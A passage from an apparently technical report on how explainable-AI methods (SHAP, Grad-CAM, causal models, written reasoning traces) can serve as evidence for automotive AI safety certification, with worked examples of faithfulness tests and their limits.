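The scores reflect only the type of output a method produces, so a causal model whose arrows are all wrong would still get 35 points. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe admissibility as necessary but not sufficient for compliance.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The rubric's theoretical basis is a hierarchy of three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out. A small structural causal model can illustrate all three. Suppose the pedestrian detector reports a person when its confidence C is at least 0.5, and that for pictures containing a person

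$$C = 0.9 - 0.3N - 0.1G + U$$

N is 1 at night and 0 by day, G is 1 with glare and 0 without, and U stands for everything else and averages zero. Half the pictures were taken at night. Glare appears in 80% of the night pictures and 20% of the day pictures, so the graph has an arrow from night to glare. It also has arrows from both night and glare to confidence.

**Association** concerns what you can infer from one observation about another. In these data, the average confidence is 0.56 in pictures with glare and 0.84 in pictures without it, a difference of 0.28. Most of this difference is due to night, because most pictures with glare were taken at night.

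**Intervention** concerns what would happen if someone changed a variable. Pearl writes removing glare as do(G = 0). In the model, the analyst deletes the arrow into glare, sets G to 0 for every picture and recalculates. The average confidence is then 0.75, compared with 0.65 if every picture has glare. The difference is only 0.10, so an engineer who fitted an anti-glare filter because of the association would get a smaller improvement than expected.

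**Counterfactual** questions concern what would have happened in one particular case. Accident investigators need answers to such questions. Suppose the detector's confidence was 0.46 for a woman in a night picture with glare, so it missed her. The equation gives 0.50 without U, so U was −0.04. If we keep that value and remove the glare, the confidence becomes 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.56, so the detector would have found her.

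Data about associations generally can't show what an intervention would do, because different causal graphs could produce the same averages. Priyadershi and colleagues classify SHAP, Grad-CAM and written traces as association-level methods. They argue that these methods therefore cannot quantify a causal effect (H2) or meet the incident-investigation criterion of separating a root cause from a symptom.

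A structural causal model can be used to answer all three kinds of question if its graph and equations are right. Both were given in the example, but in practice experts draw the graph or an algorithm learns it from data. The PC algorithm, one of two that Priyadershi and colleagues used, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes a connection if a statistical test detects no dependence between the two variables after controlling for others. The graph can therefore omit a weak effect that the test does not detect.

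### Where the gap is large

For each stage, the rubric compares the best causal method with the best non-causal one. If C is the set of criteria at a stage, K the two causal methods, N the four others and σ(m) the points of method m, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K}\sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N}\sigma(m)}{2|C|}$$

Hazard identification has four criteria, worth up to 8 points in total. The structural causal model scores all 8. The highest-scoring non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of 5 points, or 62.5% of the maximum.

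Priyadershi and colleagues call a stage "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30%, which three stages exceed.

| Stage | Best causal | Best non-causal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0% |
| Data management | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50% |
| Model verification | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0% |
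| Runtime monitoring | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0% |
| Incident investigation | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, while Grad-CAM is admissible only for verification. Written traces score highest for model development and tie with causal models for runtime monitoring, where the criteria require a signal that the car can compute while driving. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude from two surveys of explainable-driving research that structural causal models are not used at any stage of current practice. Engineers would therefore have little experience with these models at the three stages where they score best on the rubric.

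The verdicts depend on scores that the researchers assigned themselves. When they moved any single score by one step, the difference stayed above 30% in all three stages. Two such changes would be enough to overturn the verdict for incident investigation, where the difference would fall from 4 points to 2 (25%), or for data management, where it would fall from 3 points to 1 (17%). Hazard identification would need three changes. Five of the 19 criteria, including H2 and H3, are the researchers' own formalisations of what a clause implies, so a different reader could easily change more than one score.

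Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters score the matrix blind, and have promised to downgrade any contested verdict. Until then, the scores are best read as one team's careful argument. All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which supplies driving models that produce written traces. That is a reason for caution, although such traces scored only 15 of 38 points on the rubric. The researchers' attachment to their own thesis seems a more likely source of bias than their employer.

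### What happened on 1,996 driving clips

The researchers tried three of the six methods on one NVIDIA driving model, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera pictures and produces both a planned path and a written reason for it. They used 1,996 real driving clips and seven types of disturbance: brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. Each clip had 39 disturbed versions plus the original, which gave 79,840 rows of data. They repeated the analysis on ten random splits into training and test clips.

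For SHAP, they trained a separate model to predict how far a disturbance would shift the planned path, then computed SHAP values for its predictions. They looked at silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre while the written reason stayed the same. SHAP put the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases, so an engineer who checked only those five would have missed the cause almost half the time. This may be partly due to the predictor, which explained only about 12% of the variation in path shifts on test clips, since SHAP can't recover a relationship that the predictor didn't learn.

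The structural causal model did worse than its 35 points might suggest. It found a path from brightness, darkness and noise to the shift in all ten splits, but its graph never included fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Relaxing the statistical threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 added fog, but the other three were still missing at 0.10.

These disturbances did affect the driving model, since a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven types. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing arrows to their statistical test, which had trouble detecting the effects because they were small and at least 92% of the entries for each of these disturbances were zeros. An engineer who relied on the graph alone would have wrongly concluded that rain doesn't change the planned path.

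They also tested whether a learned method could identify the disturbance from its downstream effects alone, as an investigator might have to after a crash. It was right 30.4% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer, which would have been right 30.8% of the time. Under the rubric, causal methods are necessary at three stages, including incident investigation, but in this test the causal approach was not yet useful.

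One case shows how all three methods can fail together. The car was approaching a stop signal slowly when a brightness disturbance shifted its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the disturbance eighth, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a later effect of the disturbance. The written reason did not change, but this tells us little because the researchers had picked the case from the silent failures.

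A better test of the written reasons uses all 19,461 disturbed rows with the largest shifts. Some part of the reason changed in 48.4% of them, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the reason changed would have missed just over half of these shifts.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, report a more favourable result for a similar monitor. They ran the driving model Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 clips under eight conditions of noise, lighting and fog. The model's path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when its written reason changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. Across the eight conditions, the correlation between changed reasons and shifted paths was 0.99.

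That figure comes from comparing eight averages, but a monitor has to work one moment at a time, and for individual samples the correlation was 0.53. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also counted a reason as changed if a single word differed. In dark pictures, 39% of the reasons changed, while the path's average error against the route actually driven grew by only 5 centimetres. Such a monitor could be one alarm among several, but it would be noisy.

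### Screening with a method of the wrong type

The pilot separates two questions that an assessor should ask in turn: whether this type of output could contain the evidence the clause calls for and, if so, whether the content is right. The fitted causal model's output could contain that evidence, but its content is wrong for rain, blur and blocked sensors. Because its graph looks like the evidence a safety analysis needs, the omission may be harder to notice than a gap in a list of SHAP values.

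A method that is inadmissible as evidence can still guide testing. Priyadershi and colleagues suggest using correlational methods to find candidate triggers and decide what to investigate first. Suppose the maker of the pedestrian detector has 40 possible triggering conditions and the budget to test ten thoroughly. The team could use SHAP values to rank the conditions and help choose the ten. If a harmless condition ranks highly, the team wastes one test. It is more dangerous if a harmful condition ranks 30th, because it might go untested, so the team should add conditions that experts consider dangerous, whatever their rank. The safety case would then rest on the test results, and the SHAP ranking would appear only to explain the order of testing.

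### What "causal" means to a safety engineer

The rubric depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues interpret clauses that call for causal evidence. They take "causal" in Pearl's sense, and acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria more neutral between methods. Their reading has some support, since they report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, although an applicant may choose others.

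The document's history supports a looser meaning. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) proposed that the coming ISO/PAS 8800 should refer to a causal model of safety. AcademicJobs' *Simon Burton* profile credits him with leading the specification's development. In his model, limits in the training data or the design cause insufficiencies, certain inputs turn these into errors, and uncaught errors become failures. Engineers identify the causal links by "qualitative engineering judgements" and by studying statistical correlations, neither of which requires Pearl's do-operator.

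Burton analyses a pedestrian detector as an example. One row of his analysis traces incorrect classification to poor generalisation and then to an underspecified task, and proposes a balanced training set as the remedy. A team of engineers can write this directed chain from cause to error in a meeting. Burton says explanation methods may not directly measure anything that leads to a failure, but a heat map can help engineers analyse why the detector failed on particular inputs.

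The looser reading matters most for hazard identification, where the rubric's gap is largest. ISO places hazard analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves it to vehicle-level engineering. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the AI safety life cycle assumes finished safety analyses and system-level requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also treat the system's hazards as an input to AMLAS. The clauses behind H1 therefore concern a later safety analysis of the AI system. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that they broadened the AMLAS scoping stage to include hazard identification.

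Engineers already identify vehicle hazards without explanation methods. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) did so for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language. They listed five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as reversing or overtaking. They then asked what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated the results much as engineers do under ISO 26262. An applicant could do the same for the pedestrian detector before anyone trains it.

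An applicant who wants to submit an explanation method's output as the cause-and-effect chain itself can't use SHAP or a heat map. But this evidence doesn't support the broader claim that, for compliance, "causal XAI is structurally required".

### Intervening on the model or on the world

Priyadershi and colleagues also classify SHAP too simply. The usual version swaps reference values into the model, which is an intervention, but only on the model's inputs. For the stopping-distance model, SHAP correctly shows how the prediction changes when someone changes the speed entry from 50 to 70.

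Changing one input to a model may have a different effect from changing the same condition on the road. Suppose a braking model takes in the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. SHAP can change the speed input and leave the distance input alone, but on a real road, a driver who speeds up also closes the distance. The chain in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with a condition on the road, so an effect calculated by changing one input covers only the last part of that chain.

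Crediting SHAP for these interventions would not change the conclusion on hazard identification. SHAP now scores at most 3 of the 8 points there, and full marks for a quantified effect would add at most 2. That would still leave a gap of at least 3 points, or 37.5%.

A bigger omission is that the rubric has no column for experiments. Priyadershi and colleagues compared clean clips with copies to which they had added disturbances, so neither night-time nor traffic could be confounded with the disturbances. By Pearl's definition this is an intervention on the camera picture, though they describe the comparison as correlational. It also gave the best result in the pilot, recovering all seven disturbance types, and it is the kind of test that ISO 21448 describes as injecting potential triggering conditions.

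An injection test might get 6 of the 8 points for hazard identification under the rubric. It measures the size of an effect and controls confounding. It would earn only partial credit for the chain, because it shows the start and end but not the links between them. The same goes for the list of triggers, because the test covers only the conditions someone thought to inject. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog, so the applicant would have to show that both affect the detector in the same way.

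For the pedestrian detector, an applicant could use ordinary safety analysis to write the chain and injection tests to measure how much each triggering condition raises the miss rate. A structural causal model would be worth the extra effort mainly where nobody can run the experiment, for example when engineers need to separate the effects of conditions that occurred together in field data. The applicant should then inject at least one condition that the fitted graph leaves out, to check that it doesn't affect the miss rate.

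## How can an assessor test whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

An explanation can have the right form for a clause and still misdescribe the model. Two interviewees told Fresz and colleagues that certifiers normally assume evidence is correct. Ordinary evidence is correct if it matches the actual product and process, which an honest applicant can normally ensure. An honest applicant can't vouch for a heat map as easily, because the software that produced it may be wrong without anyone knowing.

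An unfaithful explanation can also look better than a faithful one. If the pedestrian detector relies on reflective strips, a faithful heat map marks the strips, while an unfaithful one might mark the whole person, which seems more sensible. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) evaluates explanations against whatever influences the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. A faithful explanation can therefore still mislead people about the data.

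There is no reference explanation of a large network to check against, so the available tests of faithfulness are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because conclusions about it can vary across tasks and models.

### Randomising what the model has learned

If a heat map describes a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in one layer at a time while keeping the others, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them.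 This network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that produces the same map for it as for a properly trained network can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

They ran the tests on a large photo classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Grad-CAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values, failed because its maps stayed the same however many weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that outlines objects without any trained model, so an assessor would see a crisp outline of the pedestrian whether the model's weights were trained or random.

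Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture, often a black one, to the real picture, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original pattern almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

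The verdict can thus depend on how the tester measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the brightest tenth of its patches overlapped with the original brightest tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. To see how this can happen, suppose a map gives four patches the values 10, 11, 10 and 9, and after randomisation gives them 10, 9, 10 and 11. The cosine similarity is 398/402 = 0.99, although the brightest patch has become the dimmest.

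*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a test in which the last three layers of an image network were randomised. For one explanation method, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation was about 1.00, while their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56. An applicant who chose the measure after the test could therefore report either a pass or a failure. The assessor should ask the applicant to commit, before the test, to a measure that fits how people will read the map.

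Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove much on its own. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomised a weather model with five seeds, and several methods' maps collapsed to nearly constant fields, as they should. The paper treats this as a necessary check that doesn't establish scientific validity. A method that highlighted an arbitrary pixel calculated from the weights would pass too. The test also requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

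### Deleting the inputs that matter most

A deletion test needs only the model's outputs. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight criteria of faithfulness into a common form. One of them, AOPC, is the average fall in the score. If s(x) is the score for picture x, and the tester erases the k highest-ranked regions S_k for k from 1 to K, it is

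$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

Suppose the pedestrian detector gives a picture taken at dusk a score of 0.90. Two heat maps rank four regions of the picture differently. For each map, the tester covers the regions with grey in the order the map ranks them.

| Regions covered | Map A's next region | Score | Map B's next region | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
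| 0 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 1 | Reflective strip | 0.50 | Legs | 0.80 |
| 2 | Torso | 0.30 | Torso | 0.65 |
| 3 | Legs | 0.15 | Background | 0.60 |
| 4 | Background | 0.10 | Reflective strip | 0.10 |

The average fall is 0.64 for map A (0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80) and 0.36 for map B (0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.80), so map A is more faithful by this measure. The tester should also try random orders, because covering any part of a picture tends to lower the score. If random orders averaged 0.50, map B would pick out the important parts of the picture less well than chance.

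In an insertion test, the tester instead starts with a blank picture and restores the highest-ranked regions first. If the explanation is faithful, the score should rise quickly.

A weakness of both tests is that something has to replace the removed part of the image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on the same network, using over 2,000 photographs. When they changed the replacement, for example from a constant colour to noise, the deletion test ranked the methods differently.

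They also proved that this happens with linear models, and the stopping-distance model shows why. For the car at 70 km/h with a load of 0.2 tonnes, SHAP ranks speed first (12 metres against −1), while LIME ranks load first (coefficients of 10 against 0.6). If the tester replaces each value with its average, speed moves the prediction by 12 metres and load by 1, so the test favours SHAP. If the tester adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value, speed moves the prediction by 0.3 metres on average and load by 5, so the test favours LIME. Neither explanation is wrong, and the results differ only because the tester changed the values in a different way.

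Insertion rankings changed much less across 11 fillings and 14,000 explanations. This stability offers limited reassurance, because 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything the network had seen in training, where its behaviour is a poor guide to normal use. None of the common fillings both removed the information and kept the picture realistic, and the network often confidently recognised an object in a picture made only of filling. Picard and colleagues reduced the problem, but didn't eliminate it, by generating a filling from the network itself.

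Another remedy is to change how the model is trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model has also trained on inputs changed in that way. The maker of the pedestrian detector could include pictures with covered patches in the training data, so that the deletion test no longer uses a kind of input that is new to the network. The maker would have to decide this before the model is frozen, because an assessor can't ask for it afterwards.

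### Why two good criteria can give opposite answers

Even with a perfect filling, the tester has to decide what the explanation claims. Take an explanation that simply names a set of regions R as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes R, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only R:

$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

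A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. In another hypothetical image, also with a score of 0.90, one explanation highlights the strip and another highlights the head.

| Explanation | Score without the region | COMP (higher is better) | Score with only the region | SUFF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Head | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

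The head wins on comprehensiveness and the strip on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible between these two criteria, and between each of them and a third one called infidelity. Infidelity uses the attributions φ to predict how the score will respond to a random change I, and averages the squared errors:

$$\text{INFD} = E\Bigl[\bigl(\varphi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

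The formula treats an attribution as an effect per unit of input. If the car slows down by 10 km/h, LIME's attribution of 0.6 metres per km/h correctly predicts a change of 6 metres. SHAP's attribution of 12 metres would predict 120 metres, because the 12 metres are the total effect of driving 20 km/h above the average. Dividing 12 by 20 gives 0.6 and removes the error, which would otherwise make a tester fail SHAP for a difference in units.

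Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the choice of criterion has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. The assessor needs a criterion like comprehensiveness for the claim that the detector doesn't depend on reflective strips. Sufficiency fits better for the claim that the detector can recognise a person from body shape alone.

Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the high use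 of credit, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high use of credit would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

The same thing could happen in road safety. If a detector fails mainly when glare and rain coincide, a method that splits the joint effect between them could rank both below a lesser hazard. An engineer looking for the most useful single repair would then start with that lesser hazard.

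### Repeating the explanation

SHAP usually draws a random sample of reference data, so a second run can give different numbers for the same model and input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a confident credit refusal. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the next ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

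Their protocol uses two random seeds. One controls the training of the model and the other the choice of reference data, so a tester can change one and hold the other fixed. They ran five seeds with 100 reference cases each, which gives ten pairs of explanations per input. One of their measures of disagreement compares the sets A and B of top features in two runs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

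If two runs share two of their top three features, the union contains four features and D is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. D was 1 for the refused applicant.

The instability appeared across four data sets and several types of model, even when the model was highly confident in its prediction. On larger data sets the reference sample usually caused more of it, and on smaller ones the training did. Measuring the plain distance between two lists of SHAP values could make them look stable even when the leading feature had changed. Summarising the reference data into clusters made the runs agree better, but could move the results away from those the full reference data would give. A single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so an applicant would normally test a sample of the cases.

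Testers can also make small changes to the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, includes a test in which the tester shifts the inputs and adjusts the model so that its behaviour stays exactly the same. Any change in the explanation is then a fault of the explanation method. Without that adjustment, the result is harder to interpret, because a small change to the input may change the model's behaviour, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

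Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an edge detector draws the same outline every time without using the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rely on different features. Suppose a car has two speed sensors that nearly always agree. One trained model might use the first sensor, and a retrained copy the second. Averaging the explanations over many copies gives a stable result that credits the sensors equally, but it doesn't rank them and may describe none of the individual models. An assessor certifies one frozen model, so that model's own explanation matters more than the average. The applicant should expect to redo the explanation after retraining.

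### Comparing several methods

Many practitioners check one method against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. The researchers derived six measures from these answers, the simplest of which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.

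They then compared six methods on four data sets. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which segments mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 over individual pixels, so how much methods disagree may depend on how finely the tester divides the picture.

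In a separate study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations of a criminal risk score. They picked SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Krishna and colleagues also report that about 12 of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work (86%) either used an arbitrary rule to settle them or did not know how to.

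When two explanation methods disagree, one of them isn't necessarily wrong, as the SHAP and LIME results for the stopping-distance model showed. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a developer can train a model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this, with agreement between explanation methods as an adjustable goal of training.

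### Planting a known dependence

The most direct test uses a model for which the tester already knows the correct explanation. The tester plants a cue in the training data, confirms that the model has learned to use it, and checks whether the explanation method finds it.

For example, an engineer could train a copy of the pedestrian detector on pictures in which a small blue square nearly always accompanies a person. She adds the square to 1,000 pictures of empty roads, and the copy now detects a person in 700 of them, so it uses the square. Without this step, she might blame the explanation method for missing a cue that the model had ignored. She then computes heat maps for 200 pictures with the square, and 180 of the maps mark it, so the method's sensitivity is 90%.

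She also needs a control, so she trains a second copy with the squares scattered at random and confirms that adding a square doesn't change its reports. If 20 of 200 heat maps mark the square anyway, the specificity is also 90%. If 180 mark it, the specificity is 10%, and the method is marking conspicuous squares whether or not the model uses them.

This test is limited because a method that finds a blue square may miss a subtle texture, and because the copy isn't the model that will go into the car. Still, benchmarks like this are a better basis for choosing a method than popularity. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which used both synthetic and real data tables, no single method was best under all conditions.

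On a real model, testers can compare the explanation with the effects of direct interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes such a test on 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation between SHAP's importance scores and the measured effects was 0.26 in the linear version and 0.28 in the nonlinear one. In both versions, the signs of SHAP's scores had no significant relationship to whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

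### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions this kind of failure is inherent in the method. The theorem covers complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus its average, as SHAP values do. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

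The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near one input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose slightly. It has two further assumptions:

- Some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition.

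Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attributions to choose between two possible behaviours satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The blue-square method, with 90% sensitivity and 10% specificity, is no better, because its gain in sensitivity is matched by an equal loss in specificity.

Suppose a model's only input is speed. It predicts a stopping distance of 49 metres at 70 km/h, and its average prediction is 38 metres. Completeness then forces the attribution of speed to be 11 metres. The prediction might rise, stay flat or fall between 65 and 75 km/h, as long as the predictions at other speeds keep the average at 38 metres. The attribution is the same in all three cases, so an assessor can't use it to tell which one is true.

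A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results. An applicant would be making the same inference by arguing that an insulin pump is unaffected by a sensor artefact because the artefact's SHAP value is zero.

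The guarantee covers the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't show how well SHAP works on the models people actually train. In experiments with ten networks for each of eight data sets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular data sets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. Even in a very simple family of curves, where the theorem doesn't apply, the attribution had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves.

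People sometimes state the result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. The theorem doesn't cover every method, and SHAP values remain correct by their own definition. Several tasks also escape it:

- **Linear models.** The attributions recover the model's behaviour exactly.
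- **Very small changes.** The plain gradient answers these questions reliably.
- **Direct questions to the model.** The tester changes the feature many times and records the output.

The last approach comes with a formula. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, and the tester wants to know whether it moves by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the specificity is perfect and the sensitivity is

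$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. That is practical for a watermark, but the tester would have to group the pixels to test a whole photograph. The tester also needs a trustworthy value for L. The editing test on reflective strips follows the same principle, because it measures the effect of the strips instead of inferring it from a map.

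Grouping features may also help explanation methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility proof that applies to very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score a whole group.

### What an acceptance test should record

Test results depend so much on the tester's choices that an assessor can learn little from a report stating only that an explanation "passed". Sarpong and Commey have proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution results, arguing that every attribution method rests on assumptions its users should disclose. An acceptance record for the pedestrian detector could disclose the assumptions behind the tests in the same way. The limits below are invented, and the applicant would have to justify them from the claim.

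| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The heat maps reveal when the detector relies on reflective strips |
| Model | The compressed version that runs in the car, with its version number |
| Method and settings | SHAP over picture segments, with 100 named reference pictures |
| Randomised weights | Five seeds; overlap of the brightest tenth below 0.2 |
| Deletion | 500 pictures chosen by the assessor; strips replaced with plain fabric and, separately, with grey; comparison with 100 random orders |
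| Repetition | Five seeds; same top segment in at least 90% of pairs |
| Planted cue | A strip-like mark; sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% |
| Conduct | Date on which the team fixed the limits, who ran each test, and every failed attempt |

The last entry matters because an applicant who tries six fillings and reports the best one has much weaker evidence than one who named the filling in advance. Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, so the assessor should rerun some of the tests on the delivered model.

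### Who answers for a wrong explanation

Fresz and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, but the researchers consider this hardly possible with current methods. Otherwise, certifiers would have to examine how the applicant generated each explanation, which takes deep knowledge of AI and XAI.

The two duties are compatible. An applicant can't promise that a heat map is true, but it can promise that it ran a named method on a named version of the model and that the test results are real and complete. Similarly, laboratories don't guarantee every reading from a measuring instrument, but they do answer for its calibration and stated error. The applicant chose the method and has full access to the model, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for that record.

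The assessor would then be responsible instead for judging whether the tests suit the claim. Accepting a sufficiency score as proof that a detector doesn't depend on reflective strips would be the assessor's mistake, even if every number in the file were accurate. An assessor without the necessary staff could pay an independent laboratory to rerun the tests, but someone on the certifying side would still have to know which tests to order.

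## When do explanations fail to show how the data are related?

SHAP values can pass every faithfulness test and still mislead an assessor. Faithfulness concerns what the model uses to compute its output, but people who read an explanation often want to know which inputs are related to the target, the quantity the model should predict. The inputs the model uses can differ from those related to the target, even when the model makes no mistakes.

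### A perfect model with an irrelevant input

Suppose a model has to stop a machine before one of its bearings fails. One sensor, x₁, sits on the bearing and records vibration from wear, z, plus vibration from neighbouring machines, d. A second sensor, x₂, sits on the floor and records only d. Wear and floor vibration are independent, and in suitable units each has mean 0 and variance 1. The target is the wear:

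$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = z, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model f subtracts the floor vibration and recovers the wear exactly. Nobody could predict wear from the floor sensor alone better than by guessing.

When z = 1 and d = 2, the bearing sensor reads 3 and the floor sensor reads 2. The model is linear and both averages are zero, so each SHAP value is the input's weight times its reading. That gives 1 × 3 = 3 for the bearing sensor and −1 × 2 = −2 for the floor sensor. They add up to 1, the correct output. These values describe the model accurately, but an engineer could easily conclude from them that floor vibration is a sign of a healthy bearing.

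The SHAP values also change with the floor vibration while the wear stays the same.

| d | Bearing sensor reads | Floor sensor reads | Output | SHAP, bearing sensor | SHAP, floor sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the last row, all the evidence of wear seems to come from the floor sensor.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. It is useful because both wear and floor vibration affect the bearing sensor. If that sensor reads 3, the wear must be 1 when the floor vibration is 2, and 3 when it is 0. Among moments with the same bearing reading, more floor vibration means less wear, although the two are unrelated overall. Researchers who study causation call a variable with two causes, like the bearing reading,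 a collider.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In its equation, glucose starts at 85, rises by 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate and is 40 higher with diabetes. Without random noise, a reading of 133 fits both a healthy patient who ate 120 grams and a diabetic patient who ate 20. For the same reading, a good model therefore estimates a lower risk of diabetes when breakfast was larger. The Shapley values for carbohydrate then show a negative association with diabetes, and someone who took them for medical knowledge might recommend large breakfasts.

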